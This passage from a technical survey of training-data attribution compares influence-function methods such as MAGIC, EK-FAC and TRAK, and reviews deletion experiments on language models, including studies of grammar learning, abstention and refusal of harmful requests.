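Attribution worked much better over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues resumed training from a saved checkpoint on new data, computed attribution scores using only the steps in that window, and tested the scores by retraining from the same checkpoint. The table shows their results for the 86-million-parameter model, where each training example is a block of 512 tokens.

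| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Longer windows did worse, and so did a window with only 64 blocks per step (0.08). With a fixed amount of data, smaller batches mean more steps, so the tests don't fully separate the effect of batch size from that of window length. For the larger model, four windows of 100 steps, with 512 blocks per step, had median LDS values between 0.86 and 0.99. A much simpler score, the dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, never exceeded 0.21. SOURCE would have been a stronger baseline, but it exceeded the study's computing budget.

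The rankings of individual blocks did not carry over to other runs, even when only the batch size or the optimiser changed, but patterns in the type of data did. Worked solutions and isolated arithmetic facts were consistently more than twice as common as expected among both the 5 per cent most helpful blocks and the 5 per cent most harmful. This shows that the model is sensitive to these types of data, but not that they help overall. To test that, Lee and colleagues deleted each type and trained for eight epochs. Without worked solutions, the model solved none of the problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. Part of this effect may come from the format, which worked solutions share with the test problems.

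### When the formula assumes the wrong optimiser

MAGIC differentiates through whichever optimiser the training run used. Unrolling methods that need less compute usually assume plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Removing an example can affect the two optimisers' steps very differently. Suppose the first batch contains two examples with gradients 3 and 1. In plain gradient descent, removing the first example shrinks the step from $4\eta$ to $\eta$. Adam's first step has size $\eta$ with or without that example, because Adam divides the gradient by its own magnitude. The formula for gradient descent would therefore predict a change of $3\eta$ in a step that stays the same.

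In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive a version for AdamW. It tracks how removing an example affects the parameters and the optimiser's running averages of the gradient and its square. In their tests, they removed one example from a single update, repeated the rest of the run, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The table shows the highest and lowest learning rates for each model.

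| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Gradient-descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

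Using the right optimiser improved the correlation in every case and roughly doubled it for the language models. The convolutional network had the largest relative gain, sixfold, but this gain is the least useful because both scores are close to zero.

The new formula needs about three times as much memory and computation as the old one. It also rules out random projection, because AdamW scales each parameter separately and a projection mixes them. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters, and for the language models they average over ten such subsets.

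The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the removal. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the first-order expansion, but they include in the expansion error the error from replacing each step's Hessian with an average of products of gradients. The poor correlations at high learning rates may therefore come from the approximate Hessian as much as from the expansion in the data weights, which could reconcile them with MAGIC's near-perfect results.

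Their advice for selecting training data agrees with the evidence for short windows. They scored each candidate by its predicted effect a fixed number of steps ahead. For the fully connected network, the best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect, but the errors eventually outweigh the gain.

### Sharing backward passes between queries

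For one query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC take many times longer. But TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly any extra compute for more queries, whereas MAGIC needs the equivalent of three to five training runs for each one, so 500 queries would take the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 runs.

Chen and colleagues reduce this by measuring combinations of queries. The exact influence scores form a table with one row per query and one column per training example. The backward recursion is linear in its starting vector, so starting it from a weighted sum of the query gradients gives the same weighted sum of the rows. After a limited number of passes, they estimate each row by projecting it onto the space spanned by the measured combinations. These rows have $n$ entries each, whereas TRAK projects gradients with $d$ entries each. The projection needs the dot product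 of every unknown row with each measured combination. One additional forward pass per combination gives all of these dot products, a step they credit to *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026), which presents a scheme for predicting a model's loss after data deletion.

With too few measurements, the estimates for different queries get mixed together. Suppose two queries have the rows $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so each depends on a different training example. A single pass measures their sum, $(2, 1)$, and projecting the rows onto it gives $(1.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$. The first training example now ranks highest for both, although it has no effect on the second query.

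The choice of combinations depends on the goal. A version called MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error of the table, which a few queries with very large scores can dominate. SPELL gives every query equal importance, which suits the LDS. The next table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1 per cent of the data removed.

| Backward passes | Method | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
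| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Cutting the number of passes to a fifth therefore loses about half the accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 100 passes, MAGE reproduced the table with a relative error of 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34, because most queries contribute little to the total.

Choosing the combinations better probably wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues scaled the table's rows to equal length and computed its best low-dimensional approximation, which requires the exact scores. With 100 dimensions, this approximation had an LDS of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on the stories. The queries depend on too many combinations of training examples for 100 measurements to capture.

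## How the scores hold up in language models

In some language models, deleting the training examples with the highest influence scores damages the behaviour being studied far more than deleting random examples, but in others there is no clear difference. The strongest success was in small models trained from scratch, and the clearest failure was in fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to size alone.

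### Deletions that worked

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that teach a model a grammatical rule without containing the construction it applies to. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They tested the models on pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they scored the training sentences with EK-FAC. They then deleted the 60,000 sentences it rated most helpful among those that didn't contain the phenomenon, 2.5 per cent of the data, and retrained from the same initial weights.

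Deleting the sentences EK-FAC chose for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on the other phenomena fell by a median of only 0.3 points, so EK-FAC had not simply picked sentences that are useful for every phenomenon.

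Many of the largest drops in accuracy were on constructions that the models had barely learned, including one on which they chose the right sentence only 31 per cent of the time. In those cases, deletion may only change how the models respond to the test's sentence templates. But on a construction with "only", where the models had been 82 per cent accurate, accuracy fell 42 points more than with random deletion. Dai and colleagues divide each score by a measure of the training gradient's length so that long gradients don't dominate. They caution that the experiment does not test whether the scores predict the size of an effect.

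Influence scores have also helped in fine-tuning. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that retraining a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer, on a filtered set of human preferences raised its accuracy by 1.5 per cent. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested ways of choosing which examples to remove from four harmful fine-tuning sets to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B less malicious. Scoring examples against a direction inside the model that represents the trait, instead of against particular answers, worked best on all four. Approximations that needed less compute often did as well as standard influence functions.

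### Deletions that made no clear difference

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, wanted to explain why models abstain, or decline to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instructions with answers. They then used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They retrained after deleting these examples, counting them twice or replacing their answers, and made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

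Deleting or double-counting the selected examples was not reliably better than doing the same to random ones, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Changing the weight, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead, produced no consistent pattern either. Replacing the examples' answers with statements of uncertainty worked much better. OLMo2-7B originally declined 47 per cent of the unanswerable questions. It declined 60 per cent after Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in the encouraging examples and 63 per cent after they replaced those in the discouraging ones, but only 50 per cent when they used random examples.

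They repeated the experiment on the same model with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's score on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scores 0.841.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to encourage refusal | Predicted to discourage refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
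| Replace answers with refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Replace answers with compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting the supposedly important ones, and double-counting moved the score in the wrong direction for both selected groups. Differences this small may be noise. Replacing answers with compliance had a large effect, much larger for the encouraging examples than for random ones. That difference varied between benchmarks. On WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests, the scores were almost the same, at 0.334 and 0.346.

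### Why a weak deletion does not refute a score

Redundant examples can replace one another. Suppose a model's only parameter is its answer to one kind of question, and it is trained on 100 identical examples with a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss. A ridge penalty of strength 10 pulls the parameter towards zero, so training ends at $100/110 = 0.909$. The table shows what happens when half of the examples change.

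| Change to 50 of the 100 examples | New answer | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.833 | −0.076 | −0.041 |
| Count twice | 0.938 | +0.028 | +0.041 |
| Change the target to −1 | 0 | −0.909 | −0.909 |

Deleting half the examples lowers the answer by only 8 per cent, although deleting all of them would reduce it to zero. The influence estimate for deleting a single example is accurate to within 1 per cent. Someone who deleted 50 examples and saw little change could mistakenly conclude that the scores had identified the wrong examples.

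Changing the target has a large effect because the model already fits the original examples. Each has a gradient of only −0.09, so deleting one has little effect, but changing its target to −1 gives it a gradient of 1.91. The estimate in the last row uses the difference between these two gradients. This may explain much of the contrast that Luo and colleagues found. They point out that the original score predicts the effect of giving the original answer slightly more or less weight, which rewriting the answer does not test. The advantage over random examples shows only that EK-FAC can find examples where a new answer has a large effect on the behaviour. On the smallest model, it did this better than TRAK, plain gradient dot products or the examples' losses.

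The grammar experiments also show signs of redundancy. About 18 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences, or 450,000, have a phrase between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Deleting 60,000 of them at random leaves most of the direct evidence for that kind of agreement. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to test, Dai and colleagues found that deleting 60,000 direct examples at random did less harm than deleting 60,000 indirect examples chosen by EK-FAC.

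Redundancy among training examples makes the effect of deletion small but does not reverse its direction. Where Luo and colleagues found effects opposite to the predicted direction, the cause must be noise, poor scores or interactions between examples.

### Why a plausible example does not confirm one

Similar wording can produce a high score by itself, so the fact that top-ranked training examples often resemble the query does not show that the method works. A token's gradient depends partly on the layer's input, and sentences that share words tend to have similar inputs, so their gradients can align even if deleting the training sentence would change nothing.

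Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores identify the training data that a behaviour depends on. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them from scratch without the sentences that contained a particular construction or fact. For queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they checked whether the full model's influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the effect of the construction or fact, they subtracted each sentence's score for a wrong version of the query from its score for the correct version.

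With the largest training set and the best method for each construction, removed sentences made up as much as 86 per cent of the top ten results for phrases such as "there are few cars", at most 51 per cent for two other constructions, and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, scored 100 per cent on reflexives without using the model. For facts, the best influence method reached 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

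Wording can distort the scores on facts. For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. About 22 per cent were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their normalisation of gradient lengths, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

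Low precision does not prove that the scores are wrong. This test counts a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" as a mistake, but it could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The deletions by Dai and colleagues show that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. Deleting the 60,000 sentences that BM25 rated most similar to the test pairs did less harm than deleting the sentences chosen by EK-FAC, so shared wording cannot explain their result.

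Most of the evidence in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also concerns resemblance. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and compared three gradient-based scores with the similarity of the models' internal representations. In one test, 20 of the 250 training examples were harmful, and a method succeeded if it ranked one of them first for a harmful query. For Llama2-7B, the gradient-based scores succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for representation similarity.

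Representation similarity can pass this test by grouping texts by topic, whether or not they affected the model. But the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Attacks on Llama2-7B succeeded 90 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on the mixed data, compared with 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. Scores that usually rank a harmless example first therefore fail to reflect that group effect, even if removing any one harmful example would have changed little.

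Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected. Representation similarity gave better results for classifying emotions and transforming sentences, but on arithmetic problems every method did about as well as the full dataset. This tests whether the selected examples make a good training set, which also depends on how varied they are, but it doesn't test the effect of deleting them from the full set.

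### Which approximation is responsible

Li and colleagues suggest three causes for the poor results. The first is that when the curvature matrix has low rank, damping makes its inverse almost proportional to the identity. This is true in most directions but not in those with large curvature, where training gradients tend to lie. Strong damping could still explain why LiSSA's results were almost identical to those of plain gradient dot products. Stopping the iterative solver too early would have the same effect, and the experiments do not distinguish the two explanations.

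Li and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning had not clearly converged. The gradient-based methods' retrieval accuracy fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, but they did not test each checkpoint by retraining. Dai and colleagues took their scores after 14 to 17 of 40 planned epochs, when the validation loss was lowest, and still found large effects, so an unfinished training run doesn't always make the scores useless.

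The third suggestion is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama2-7B's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, with very different results. However, an influence score is the dot product of the parameter movement with the query's gradient, so it also depends on the movement's direction. Two movements of the same length can affect a query differently, so this comparison is not evidence against the scores.

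Adapters with few parameters are another possible explanation, since Li and colleagues used LoRA throughout. But adapters alone cannot explain the results, because MAGIC predicted the effects of random deletions almost perfectly for Gemma-2B with LoRA. They may still reduce the accuracy of approximations that use less compute than MAGIC, since none of these studies compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data.

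Poor compression can make influence scores less accurate even when everything else stays the same. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* compares compressed and complete gradients on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, using the same retrained models for every method. With 96 kilobytes per example, the one-bit method had a higher LDS than the other compression methods had with 1,536 kilobytes. With 384 kilobytes, it came close to K-FAC with complete gradients, at 162 megabytes each. Deleting the examples it selected also did more damage than deleting those selected by the other compression methods.

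Random projection cannot explain the failed deletions of Luo and colleagues, because they ran EK-FAC without it. Sindlinger and colleagues projected all their gradients. Correcting the curvature estimates, or applying them before the projection instead of folding them into it, changed average precision only from 54 to 56 per cent. Because every version used projection, the comparison does not show how much projection itself reduced accuracy.

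The experiments so far do not separate group effects from the other causes of failure. Luo and colleagues changed 1,600 examples at once but selected them by their individual scores, which ignore overlaps between examples. Dai and colleagues selected 60,000 sentences the same way and succeeded. Summed individual scores also often rank groups well in convex models. To help distinguish redundancy from bad scores, researchers could calculate a group correction for the failed deletions, or delete progressively more of the related examples until the behaviour disappears.

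Repeating each deletion with several random seeds would show whether the remaining differences are larger than the noise, but this takes a lot of compute even for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models to compare their deletions across five sets of initial weights, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Fitting EK-FAC and computing the scores took 190 GPU-hours.
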